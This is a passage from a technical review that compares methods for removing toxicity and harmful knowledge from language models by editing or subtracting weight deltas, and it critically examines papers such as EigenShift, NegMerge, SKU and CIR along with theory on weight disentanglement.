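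In tests of general ability on three MMLU subjects (algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy), accuracy changed by no more than three points for any of the five models. The method also reduced toxicity in larger models. On a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, toxic outputs fell from 11.20% to 5.50%, while perplexity rose from 4.49 to 4.70.

Shaik and colleagues' results on LLaMA-2 with different settings give more evidence about whether toxicity lies in a few directions. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic outputs, with perplexity in brackets.

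| Directions damped | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.28 (6.23) | 9.35 (6.23) | 9.42 (6.24) |
| 41 | 9.37 (6.23) | 9.38 (6.24) | 9.37 (6.26) |
| 410 | 9.38 (6.23) | 9.33 (6.34) | 9.21 (6.75) |
| 1,024 | 8.97 (6.23) | 7.27 (6.76) | 4.71 (9.84) |

*The unedited model had 11.13% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 6.23.*

EigenShift's headline result comes from deleting 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. This removes a quarter of the output layer's input space, so it is hard to call the edit targeted. Deleting only the 41 highest-scoring directions had no more effect than weakening five of them by a tenth.

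The top rows are also suspicious because weakening five directions by a tenth appears to remove a sixth of all toxic outputs, while deleting those directions removes slightly less. Even reversing them ($\alpha = -1$) gave 9.36%. More likely, the 11.13% baseline came from a different run or a slightly different setup, and an unedited model under these conditions would score around 9.4%. The best setting would then have halved toxicity instead of cutting it by 58%.

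An edit to the output layer can also change wording that isn't toxic. In one of Shaik and colleagues' examples, the unedited model continues a news-style sentence about a group of men with an allegation of rape, and the edited model continues it with an allegation of assault. They present this as keeping the meaning while avoiding a toxic term. But the original sentence reported a crime and insulted nobody, so the edit mostly made it less specific.

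Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object to choosing directions by average activation, as EigenShift does. A direction may be more active in toxic text without causing it, they argue, so it may predict toxicity without controlling it. They compute how the log-probability of each toxic token $y$ changes as the final hidden state changes. With $w_j$ for the output layer's row for token $j$ and $p_j$ for that token's probability, this gradient works out as

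$$\nabla_h \log p_y = w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

They stack these gradients for many toxic tokens, apply SVD to the stack, and remove the top few directions from the hidden state during generation.

Singh and colleagues also argue that editing hidden states is inherently safer than editing the output layer, because it leaves anything perpendicular to the toxic directions untouched. That contrast doesn't apply to EigenShift. If $P$ is the projection onto EigenShift's selected directions, its edited matrix is

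$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I - (1 - \alpha)P)$$

which gives the same output as removing a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of those directions from the hidden state and leaving the output layer alone. The two methods make the same kind of edit and differ only in which directions they choose. Singh and colleagues report that their version cut average toxicity by 38% on Mistral-7B, and that it lowered the toxicity of existing detoxification systems by 8% to 20% with comparable fluency. EigenShift, which they ran from its official code, was one of the two systems they used for comparison.

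## Other ways to keep general skill out of the subtraction

Ext-Sub and Ethos both split the toxic delta after training, Ext-Sub using a reference row and Ethos using the size of the entries. Other researchers look for shared skill in, for example, what opposite fine-tunes have in common or the directions that ordinary text uses most. Some change the training so that the delta contains less ordinary skill to begin with.

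Hardly any of this work tests insults or slurs. The closest evidence concerns harmful answers, such as instructions for crimes, and much of the rest comes from image recognition or from removing facts. Some of the ideas look weaker for toxicity.

### Subtracting one behaviour from its opposite

Contrastive subtraction treats whatever two opposite fine-tunes share as general skill. Developers train one copy of the model towards the unwanted behaviour and another away from it, ideally on the same prompts, and use only the difference between the two deltas. With $s + t$ for the toxic delta and $s + n$ for its opposite, as before, the edit at strength $k$ is

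$$\theta' = \theta + k\big[(s + n) - (s + t)\big] = \theta + k(n - t)$$

The shared part $s$ cancels at every strength.

The edit doesn't add $s$ either, so the starting model must already have the skill. Direct subtraction at $\lambda = 1$ is this edit with $k = 1$, applied to the pre-trained model, which is why LLaMA-7B lost the instruction format. Applying the difference to an instruction-tuned model should avoid the problem, and Ext-Sub does this when matching rows have equal length.

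Gao and colleagues' results for direct subtraction at $\lambda = 1$ on Llama2-7B are therefore also evidence about contrastive subtraction. The edit nearly halved the number of toxic responses, although Alpaca's helpful answers are only loosely the opposite of toxic web comments.

A more closely matched opposite answer would differ from the toxic one only in its toxicity. Suppose the toxic answer is "that idiot wasted our money". If the opposite answer is "I can't help with that", $n$ contains a habit of refusing, and the edit adds $k$ times that habit to the model. "That official wasted our money" is a better opposite because it changes little besides the insult.

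Even with perfectly matched data, the edit still subtracts some of $s$ if the toxic run learns the shared part more strongly than its opposite does, and raising $k$ subtracts more of it. Each run also picks up random variation from its starting values and the order of its examples, and this variation doesn't cancel. If it is independent and equally large in the two runs, the difference contains about 1.4 times as much of it as a single delta does.

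### Keeping only what repeated fine-tunes agree on

Repeating the fine-tune is one way to reduce random variation. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) train many copies of the model on the same unwanted data with different settings, such as learning rates or image distortions. For each weight, they keep the average change if every copy moved it in the same direction, and otherwise set the change to zero. For example, changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.02, but changes of −0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0.

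In symbols, with $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ for the deltas and $M$ for a mask that is 1 where all the signs agree and 0 elsewhere, the merged delta is

$$\Delta_{\text{merged}} = M \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. They subtract this delta from the original model as in ordinary negation.

They conjecture that consistent changes come from the data and inconsistent ones from the training settings. To test this, they made CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, worse at recognising one dataset at a time, such as cars or textures. They used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, to measure how much general skill the model kept.

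| Edit to CLIP ViT-B/32 | Accuracy on eight unwanted datasets (%) ↓ | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.13 | 63.33 |
| negation, best single fine-tune | 23.63 | 60.60 |
| negation, average of all fine-tunes | 22.50 | 60.55 |
| NegMerge | 20.76 | 60.36 |

The ImageNet scores are similar because Kim and colleagues chose each subtraction strength to keep at least 95% of the original accuracy. The gain of about three points over the best single fine-tune is modest, but they also found smaller gains on two other CLIP models. When they instead kept only the changes whose signs *disagreed*, accuracy on cars was 40.2%, compared with 31.7% for the plain average and 27.4% for NegMerge. The agreeing changes therefore hold more of the unwanted skill.

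With 30 fine-tunes, NegMerge changed only 5% to 10% of the model's weights. About 48% of the entries in a single delta were already zero, probably because training had frozen part of the model, so the rule was less selective than that range suggests. It kept between a tenth and a fifth of the remaining weights, which is still far more than chance would produce, because 30 random signs would almost never all match.

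More fine-tunes don't always help. Accuracy on cars fell from 30.5% with five fine-tunes to 26.0% with fifteen, then rose to 27.4% with thirty.

For detoxification, the main difficulty is that agreement between the fine-tuned copies doesn't distinguish toxicity from shared skill. Thirty copies trained on toxic comments would all learn both insults and the style of comment threads. Both changes would pass the filter, and NegMerge has no reference delta to restore the harmless one.

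Even so, one of the image experiments suggests that the filter protects other abilities. Kim and colleagues added the merged delta to CLIP instead of subtracting it. Accuracy on cars rose from 59.6% to 87.1%, almost the same gain as with the plain average. ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.7% to 61.7%, whereas the plain average reduced it to 55.3%. The changes that the filter discarded had apparently contributed little to recognising cars but caused much of the damage to ImageNet accuracy. Some of the harm from subtracting a toxic delta may likewise come from random variation between runs, and NegMerge could remove that part.

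The method might suit text better if the copies differed in their training data as well as their settings. If one copy were trained on sports comments, another on political comments and a third on chat logs, their weight changes would probably differ more in topic and register than in hostility. Changes related to ordinary English would still pass the filter. With LoRA, the method would have to compare the signs of the products $BA$, not those of the separate matrices.

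Kim and colleagues tested the method only on image recognition. They expect it to work on language models because those models have similar transformer architectures. They also say the method lacks a theoretical justification.

The method needs no acceptable training data, although choosing the subtraction strength requires some data on what the model should keep. Kim and colleagues argue that training 10 to 30 copies adds no work, since developers would train them anyway while searching for good settings. Merging the copies also lets developers test about 20 strengths once instead of once per copy. The argument is fair for developers who run such a search, but not for those who would otherwise train only one copy.

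### Shaping the harmful fine-tune before subtracting it

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind *DExperts*) introduces Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), which aims to produce a better delta in the first place. SKU trains one harmful copy of the model with three loss terms, then subtracts the whole delta at full strength.

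1. **Guided distortion** trains the copy to give the harmful answer that belongs to each harmful prompt. On its own, this is an ordinary anti-expert.
2. **Random disassociation** trains the copy to answer each harmful prompt with harmful answers taken from *other* prompts. A question about ruining a lawn might go with instructions for robbing a bank.
3. **Preservation divergence** compares the copy with the original model on normal prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

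The paper's explanation of the third term contradicts its equations. According to the text, training pushes the copy away from the original on normal prompts, so that subtraction reverses the effect and preserves the model's ability. But in the equations, the term is the negative of the divergence and training increases it, which keeps the copy close to the original.

The equations make more sense than the explanation. If $\delta$ is a small change in the weights, the divergence between the original model and the changed one is approximately

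$$D(\theta \,\|\, \theta + \delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction of change. Replacing $\delta$ with $-\delta$ gives the same value. A delta that disturbs normal answers when added will therefore disturb them about as much when subtracted, at least while the change is small. Keeping the harmful copy close to the original on normal prompts should protect the edited model for the same reason. This treats the model's behaviour on normal prompts as the thing to protect, without having to find the weights responsible for it.

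Liu and colleagues tested SKU on OPT-2.7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the normal ones from TruthfulQA. They also removed the second and third terms in turn. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful responses to unseen harmful prompts, followed by the perplexity of responses to normal prompts.

| Loss terms used | OPT-2.7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
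|---|---|---|---|
| none (unedited) | 58.0 / 31.51 | 55.0 / 19.84 | 56.5 / 19.53 |
| guided distortion only (negation) | 23.5 / 37.64 | 39.0 / 72.22 | 38.0 / 26.41 |
| guided distortion and preservation | 22.5 / 25.21 | 32.0 / 22.94 | 32.0 / 21.81 |
| guided distortion and mismatched answers | 5.0 / 26.47 | 6.0 / 30.45 | 11.5 / 26.37 |
| all three (SKU) | 4.0 / 25.46 | 3.5 / 24.86 | 4.0 / 24.27 |

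*Lower is better for both numbers.*

The mismatched answers account for most of the reduction in harm. Liu and colleagues think they help because the copy learns a wider range of harmful content, which subtraction can remove. The extra training may also have made the delta larger, and since SKU always subtracts it at full strength, a larger delta would remove more. They don't report plain negation at higher strengths, which would have helped test this explanation.

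Size can't be the whole explanation, because mismatched answers also cut Llama2-7B's perplexity from 72.22 to 30.45. One possible reason is that training on mismatched answers teaches the harmful copy less about using the prompt and staying on topic, so subtraction removes less of that skill. This guess would be easy to test by measuring how often the edited model's answers address the question.

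The preservation term has a clearer role. When Liu and colleagues added it to guided distortion alone, Llama2-7B's perplexity fell from 72.22 to 22.94, close to the original model's 19.84. When mismatched answers were already in use, adding the term lowered perplexity by 1 to 6 points on all three models. It also slightly reduced harmful responses, most noticeably on Llama2-13B.

These scores measure fluency more than usefulness. A separate GPT-2 model computed the perplexity of the generated text, so a fluent but wrong answer could score well. Liu and colleagues also used BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each edited model's normal answers with the original's. The unedited Llama2-7B scored 0.850, SKU −1.211 and plain negation −1.341. Gradient ascent, which left the model producing near-nonsense, scored −2.115. SKU's answers were therefore far from the original's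 in meaning, and Liu and colleagues ran no exam or reasoning benchmarks to test whether those answers were still good.

GPT-4 judged which responses were harmful, under instructions to count blank, irrelevant and random answers as harmless if they contained no sensitive words. So a harmful rate of 3.5% doesn't mean the model refused sensibly in the other cases.

### SKU against a method that forgets almost everything

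*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses SKU as a baseline in tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The paper's method preserves the model's ability in one chosen domain, medicine or mathematics, and trains it to give nearly random predictions on everything else.

They tested four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Jailbreaks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.9% of attempts after SKU, compared with at most 0.3% after exclusive unlearning. SKU was still the most consistent of the methods that learn from examples of harm. Its worst result was 11.9%, compared with 28.6% for preference training, 42.1% for gradient ascent and 45.6% for Eraser, which adds random text to the harmful prompts during unlearning.

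Exclusive unlearning achieves its lower rate but removes too much skill for a general assistant. When it was used to keep only medical skill in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 13.1% to 0.5%. Sasaki and colleagues also replaced near-random output with a fixed refusal for exclusive unlearning, but not for SKU.

More importantly, Sasaki and colleagues modified SKU for their baseline. They replaced its preservation term with ordinary training on the domain they wanted to keep, then subtracted the whole delta. If the harmful copy becomes better at medicine, subtraction should make the final model worse at it. The medical results partly support this. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest Llama model's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 33.1%, whereas ordinary medical fine-tuning raised it to 38.2%.

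The mathematics results are harder to explain. Subtracting a delta that included mathematics training raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 13.1% to 30.6%, but lowered its score on MATH, a harder set, from 14.9% to 12.9%. The edit may have changed how the model formatted its answers, which can greatly affect scores when grading requires an exact match, or the implementation may differ from the description. Either way, this comparison is some evidence of how well subtraction resists jailbreaks, but very little evidence of how well the real SKU preserves skill.

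### Choosing which weights may change

Developers may also want to remove several things from one model, as Hu and colleagues did with toxicity and untruthfulness. Each subtraction can cost some general ability, and earlier ones can make later ones more damaging. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to limit this loss by controlling the fine-tune that produces each delta. Their method, ALKN, has three parts:

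- **Softer targets.** Training places less weight on tokens that the model already finds unlikely, since an earlier removal may have partly erased them.
- **A changing mask.** The mask lets only some weights train at any moment. It depends on gradients from both the unwanted data and a retain set of data to protect, and it favours weights that earlier removals left alone.
- **Smaller steps.** Weights that earlier removals did change get a lower learning rate.

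The mask is the part that tries to separate unwanted material from general skill. Let $G_u$ be the gradient of the loss on the unwanted data and $G_r$ the gradient on the retain set. Fine-tuning moves the copy by $-\alpha G_u$, so subtracting that change at strength $\lambda$ moves the real model by $+\lambda\alpha G_u$. The loss on the retain set then changes by about

$$\lambda\alpha \sum_i G_{u,i}\,G_{r,i}$$

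Weights for which the two gradients have opposite signs are safe to change, because the subtraction lowers the loss on the retain set. As printed, however, the published rule favours weights for which the signs match, which are the ones where subtraction would do the most harm. This may be a misprint or a difference in sign convention, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

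Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared ALKN with plain negation and SKU on TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors. They removed facts about five groups of these authors, one group at a time, from Phi-1.5, a small language model. The utility score combines several measures of what the model kept.

| Method | Utility after 1 removal | After 3 | After 5 | Overlap with the last group's correct answers ↓ |
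|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.985 |
| negation | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.296 | 0.303 |
| SKU | 0.493 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.335 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.331 |

ALKN's advantage grows from small after the first removal to large after five. SKU preserved slightly more than negation after the first removal but considerably less after the fifth, so its extra loss terms may not help with repeated edits.

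The ablations also suggest that most of ALKN's components matter little for a single removal. Without the mask, utility was 0.505 instead of 0.513 after the first removal, and 0.389 instead of 0.453 after five. Dropping the softer targets reduced the final score the most, to 0.335.

Someone who wants to remove only toxicity would therefore gain less from ALKN than the headline results suggest. It also needs a retain set. The main tests cover invented biographies, news articles and Harry Potter books, and an invented author's birthplace is probably much easier to separate from ordinary English than an insulting tone.

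### Removing common directions before the update

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that choosing individual weights is too fine-grained. When they unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the update also worked 84% as strongly against the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The two sentences produce similar activations because the model has to name a capital city in both.

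They then tried to filter the update, using a third fact, about Rome, to identify what to remove. When they removed individual weights, the damage to the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact, compared with 5% when they removed whole rows and columns. NegMerge and ALKN both select individual weights, so this result may point to a weakness in both, although it comes from one small example.

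CIR takes the idea further by removing common *directions*. It doesn't train an anti-expert or subtract a delta. It updates the model directly, in these steps:

1. Run the unwanted text through the model and record the activations entering each chosen layer, along with the gradients flowing back.
2. Find the average activation and the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Do the same for the gradients.
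3. Remove those directions from every activation and gradient.
4. Compute the weight update from what remains.

The update to a weight matrix from one token is proportional to $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation and $g$ the gradient. Suppose that step 3 turns $a$ into $\tilde a$, which is perpendicular to a common direction $p$. For a later input along $p$, the filtered update contributes

$$(g\,\tilde a^\top)\,p = g\,(\tilde a \cdot p) = 0$$

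so the layer handles that input exactly as before. CIR therefore protects whatever the unwanted text uses most often, on the assumption that common directions carry grammar and general concepts while rare ones carry the specific fact.

Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, but did not test it on toxicity. They removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and stopped training once the loss on WikiText rose by 0.1%. They then tried to recover the facts by fine-tuning the model on other facts from the same field. After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best baseline's for biology and 30 times as large for cybersecurity, even though they allowed the baselines to raise WikiText loss by 3%. These ratios are so large partly because the attack undid nearly all of the baselines' unlearning.

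CIR can work without acceptable data. Sondej and Yang got their best results by computing the common directions from the unwanted text itself, and training on a retain set was optional. When they skipped that training, accuracy after the attack was 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity, which they describe as worse than the results with it.

Computing the directions from the unwanted text would probably be a mistake with toxic comments. Hostility is likely to be one of the most common features of such a dataset, so CIR could classify it as general skill and protect it. Sondej and Yang say that their assumption suits knowledge, but that harmful *tendencies*, such as deceptiveness, often involve representations common across many texts. Toxicity seems much closer to a tendency than to knowledge.

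Computing the common directions from clean comments on the same site might solve this, at the cost of needing reference data again. The same filter could also apply to a finished toxic delta. If $P$ is the projection onto the common activation directions, the filtered delta is

$$BA(I - P) = B\,\big[A(I - P)\big]$$

which leaves inputs along those directions unaffected and still fits into a LoRA module of the same rank. Unlike the Ethos filter, it would protect directions that acceptable text actually uses.

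### What each method needs

The training counts below exclude searches for good settings. The NegMerge, SKU, ALKN and CIR papers don't compare their methods with Ext-Sub or Ethos in their main results, so the table can't be used to rank these methods for detoxification.

| Method | What it protects | Training runs | Acceptable data | Tested on toxic text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive subtraction | what opposite fine-tunes share | 2 | yes, ideally answers to the same prompts | only as direct subtraction at λ = 1 |
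| NegMerge | weights on which repeated fine-tunes disagree | usually 10–30 | only for choosing the strength | no, images only |
| SKU | the original model's answers to normal prompts | 1 | yes | harmful answers, not insults specifically |
| ALKN | weights that matter to a retain set or to earlier removals | 1 per removal | yes | no, biographies, news and novels |
| CIR | common directions in activations and gradients | 1, with no subtraction | optional | no, hazardous facts |

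## Testing whether toxicity and skill can be separated in the weights

All of these methods assume that some part of a toxic delta produces toxicity and little else. If no such part exists, a better way of splitting the delta won't help. Weight disentanglement, the property that would allow a clean split, has a precise definition and a measure, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the definition fits toxicity rather badly. Anyone planning an edit will probably learn more from a few tests on the actual deltas, which take little compute.

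### A definition and a way to measure it

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property for a set of deltas whose tasks have separate inputs. Take two deltas, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, with inputs $D_1$ and $D_2$ that don't overlap. The model $f$ is weight disentangled if its output splits into a sum, whatever the strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$:

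$$f(x;\, \theta + a_1\Delta_1 + a_2\Delta_2) = g_1(x;\, a_1\Delta_1) + g_2(x;\, a_2\Delta_2) + g_0(x)$$

Here $g_1$ is zero outside $D_1$, $g_2$ is zero outside $D_2$, and $g_0$ is zero on both. So the second delta doesn't change the model's output on the first task's inputs, and neither delta changes it on unrelated inputs.

Real models only approximate this, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the error:

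$$\xi(a_1, a_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\Big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x;\, \theta + a_t\Delta_t),\; f(x;\, \theta + a_1\Delta_1 + a_2\Delta_2)\big)\Big]$$

For classifiers, the distance is 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. Suppose one delta comes from film reviews and the other from quiz questions. Adding the quiz delta changes the review model's verdict on 3 reviews in 100, and adding the review delta changes the quiz model's answer on 8 questions in 100. The error is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 2.

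Negation is the special case where $a_1 = -\lambda$ and $a_2 = 0$. The first term is then zero, and the remaining term measures how often subtracting the first delta changes the original model's answers on the second task's inputs.

On CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew once both strengths exceeded 1. The low-error region was larger in bigger models. T5-Base, a text model, also had a sizeable low-error region for a pair of deltas, one from film-review sentiment and one from question answering.

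Toxicity is a harder case because it has no inputs of its own. A language model's input is the text so far, and "The mayor is a" can lead to an insult or to a job description. The prompt that Gao and colleagues used to elicit toxic text also contains no insult. Detoxification has to change what the model does after neutral prompts like these. Strict disentanglement would forbid that change if the prompts count as ordinary inputs. The shared skill $s$ has no inputs of its own either, since the model needs grammar for both toxic and non-toxic comments. Even if a model keeps toxic comments perfectly separate from recipes, there may be no clean way to split $s$ from $t$.

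### Where the property comes from

Pre-training seems to matter a great deal. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added up the deltas from eight image tasks, which raised the average accuracy of a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they repeated the experiment from random weights, the separate fine-tuned copies reached 48.5% on their own tasks, but the sum of their deltas scored 5.5%, barely above the untrained model's 5.3%. The random-start copies were worse at their own tasks and probably had to move their weights further, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pre-training. But direct measurements also showed high disentanglement error in the models that started from random weights.

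Pre-training may not separate every distinction people care about. Insults and ordinary argument, for example, appear together all over the web, unlike cars and handwritten digits, which rarely appear in the same picture.

Developers can also make deltas easier to separate by changing how they fine-tune. Linearised, or tangent-space, fine-tuning replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the pre-trained weights:

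$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, \theta + \Delta) = f(x;\, \theta) + \Delta^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta)$$

In this model, the effects of two deltas add exactly, and subtracting a delta shifts each output by exactly the opposite of what adding it would do. The OPT models lacked this symmetry. But even in a linear model, a delta can still affect the wrong inputs.

The method worked well on images. Ordinary negation cut ViT-B/32's average accuracy on the unwanted task from 48.4% to 24.0%. Linearised fine-tuning cut it to 10.9%, with ImageNet accuracy within 0.1 points of ordinary negation's. On the largest model, ViT-L/14, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 18.0% with ordinary negation and 7.9% with linearised fine-tuning.

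The drawback is that the result is a linearised network, not an ordinary model with new weights. It takes two to three times as long to run and about twice as much memory to train. A delta trained this way may not keep its advantages when subtracted from the ordinary model.

### Perpendicular deltas can still interfere

A right angle between two weight deltas guarantees very little about whether toxicity and skill are independent, so measuring the angle is a weak test of separability. The same is true of row angles in Ext-Sub and perpendicular components in Ethos.

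A neuron with two weights, both initially zero, might output $\max(0,\, w_1 + w_2 - 1)$ on some harmless input. If the reference delta is $(0.8, 0)$ and the toxic delta is $(0, -0.8)$, the two deltas are perpendicular.

| Weights | $w_1 + w_2 - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | 0 |
| Original plus reference delta | −0.2 | 0 |
| Original plus toxic delta | −1.8 | 0 |
| Negation, λ = 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
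| Direct subtraction, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Direct subtraction turns the neuron on, but negation and the two fine-tunes don't. Checking gradients at the original weights wouldn't reveal the problem, because the neuron is off there and its gradient is zero.

A high cosine can also be misleading, because two deltas can be almost parallel without affecting each other's inputs. In a linear model where toxic inputs use only the first weight, clean inputs use only the second, and no inputs use the third, the deltas $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(0, 1, 5)$ have a cosine of 0.96. But the first has no effect on clean inputs, and the second has no effect on toxic ones.

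Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (not the groups behind *DExperts* or SKU), give a better condition. If the linear approximation holds, the second delta leaves the first task alone exactly when

$$\Delta_2^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_1$$

This compares a delta with the model's gradients on particular inputs, instead of with another delta.

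### Deriving orthogonality from specialised features

Liu and colleagues think disentanglement comes from feature specialisation. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and assume that different tasks rely on different columns. Training on one task then mostly changes the columns that task relies on, and the other task's outputs aren't sensitive to those columns. Each column therefore contributes almost no interference, and the total is close to zero.

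They also derive that columns serving different tasks should be perpendicular. The derivation assumes that the inputs to each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which they attribute to normalisation layers. Layer normalisation rescales each activation vector but doesn't generally remove correlations between its entries, so this step is shaky.

As supporting evidence, they show that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90°. Random vectors would show much the same pattern, because in 768 dimensions, the width of that model, two random directions are typically within a couple of degrees of perpendicular. A randomly initialised network should therefore pass this test too, even though Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that such networks are badly entangled.

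Since real tasks share features, Liu and colleagues also propose a training method, OrthoReg. It adds a penalty on each layer's weight change to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_l \left\| (\Delta W^{(l)})^\top \Delta W^{(l)} - I \right\|_F^2$$

The penalty pushes the columns within one delta to be perpendicular and have length 1. To conclude that the deltas for different tasks are also perpendicular, the proof treats them as independent random draws. It also assumes that a task's gradients mostly point the same way, so that the angle between two deltas can be used in place of the angle between a delta and a gradient. The independence assumption is questionable for toxic and clean comments, because whatever they have in common would push both deltas in similar directions.

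Even so, the method did bring the deltas closer to perpendicular in the image experiments, and it usually improved forgetting.

| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B/32, standard | ViT-B/32, OrthoReg | ViT-L/14, standard | ViT-L/14, OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 25.05 | 18.55 | 18.09 | 16.33 |
| Linearised | 11.47 | 11.39 | 8.36 | 8.36 |
| Attention layers only | 19.39 | 15.67 | 24.85 | 14.67 |
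| LoRA on attention layers | 20.10 | 19.19 | 22.17 | 13.94 |

*Average accuracy (%) on the unwanted task after negation; lower is better. Every edit kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.*

OrthoReg added almost nothing to linearised fine-tuning on these two models, and linearised fine-tuning alone still produced more forgetting than OrthoReg combined with any other method. The large LoRA gain on ViT-L/14 came with a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 75.81% to 74.45%, so part of the gain may come from a stronger subtraction.

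LoRA can't satisfy the penalty, because a matrix of rank 16 has at most 16 mutually perpendicular non-zero columns and an OPT-1.3B query matrix has 2,048 columns. With $d$ columns and rank $r$, the penalty is always at least $d - r$. It may still help training, but the theory doesn't describe the weights that result. Liu and colleagues didn't test the method on text.

### When subtraction provably works

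*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which negation works, without linearising the network. The model is a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether a pattern $\mu$ or its opposite $-\mu$ appears more often in the input. The similarity of two tasks is $\rho = \mu_1^\top \mu_2$, which runs from −1 to 1.

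They keep task 1 and remove task 2 with the edit

$$\theta + \Delta_1 - \lambda\Delta_2$$

which has the same form as direct subtraction. The guarantees depend on $\rho$:

- For unrelated tasks ($\rho = 0$), any $\lambda \geq 0$ removes task 2. The bound on task 1's loss grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so very strong subtraction can still do harm.
- For contradictory tasks ($\rho < 0$), subtraction works up to a strength of order $1/\rho^2$. The paper gives the lower end of the range in three inconsistent ways.
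- For aligned tasks ($\rho > 0$), there is no guarantee for subtraction at all. The theorem covers only leaving $\Delta_2$ out or *adding* a little of it, and only if the tasks aren't too similar.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so subtraction might still work on aligned tasks. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in an image model that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits so that colour was a helpful, useless or misleading clue.

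| Relation between tasks | Measured similarity | Best λ | Accuracy on task to keep (%) | Accuracy on task to remove (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.164 | 0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0 | 95.20 | 90.51 |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | 1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 |

For the aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best. The contradictory result is less impressive than it looks, because 4.97% accuracy on a two-way question is far below the 50% expected by chance. The model had learned to give the opposite answer instead of forgetting the task.

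Toxic and clean comments don't fit neatly into any of the three cases. They are aligned in grammar and subject matter but contradictory in whether to insult someone, and a single number can't capture both. The theorem counts $\lambda = 0$ as successful removal for unrelated tasks because its starting model never learned task 2. But a pre-trained language model already writes toxic text, so leaving out the toxic delta doesn't remove any of that toxicity.

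Their language experiment is closer to the practical problem. They first trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a delta for the first Harry Potter book at full strength. Overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With LoRA, the declines were 36%, 24% and 14%. In detoxification, the second Harry Potter book probably corresponds to clean comments from the same website as the toxic ones, which are what a developer most wants to protect.

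### Does toxicity behave like a separate task?

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) compared toxic language with dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for biological weapons. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters instead of subtracting deltas, so their study is better evidence about where toxicity is located in a model than about whether subtraction works.

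For dangerous knowledge, their objective turns the model's hidden states on the unwanted text toward a random direction and preserves their direction on ordinary text. On toxic text, it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then designed a separate objective for toxicity. At each of nine layers, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the hidden state) to recognise toxic text, then fine-tuned the model to shrink the part of its hidden state along the probe's direction. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

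They conclude that the two problems need different methods. That may be right, but the toxicity objective also had an advantage because its probes were trained on human toxicity labels. They don't report the reverse test, which would apply the toxicity objective to dangerous knowledge. The knowledge objective wasn't reliable on dangerous knowledge either. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.00 on a measure that combines forgetting with retained ability, compared with 0.29 for the unedited model.

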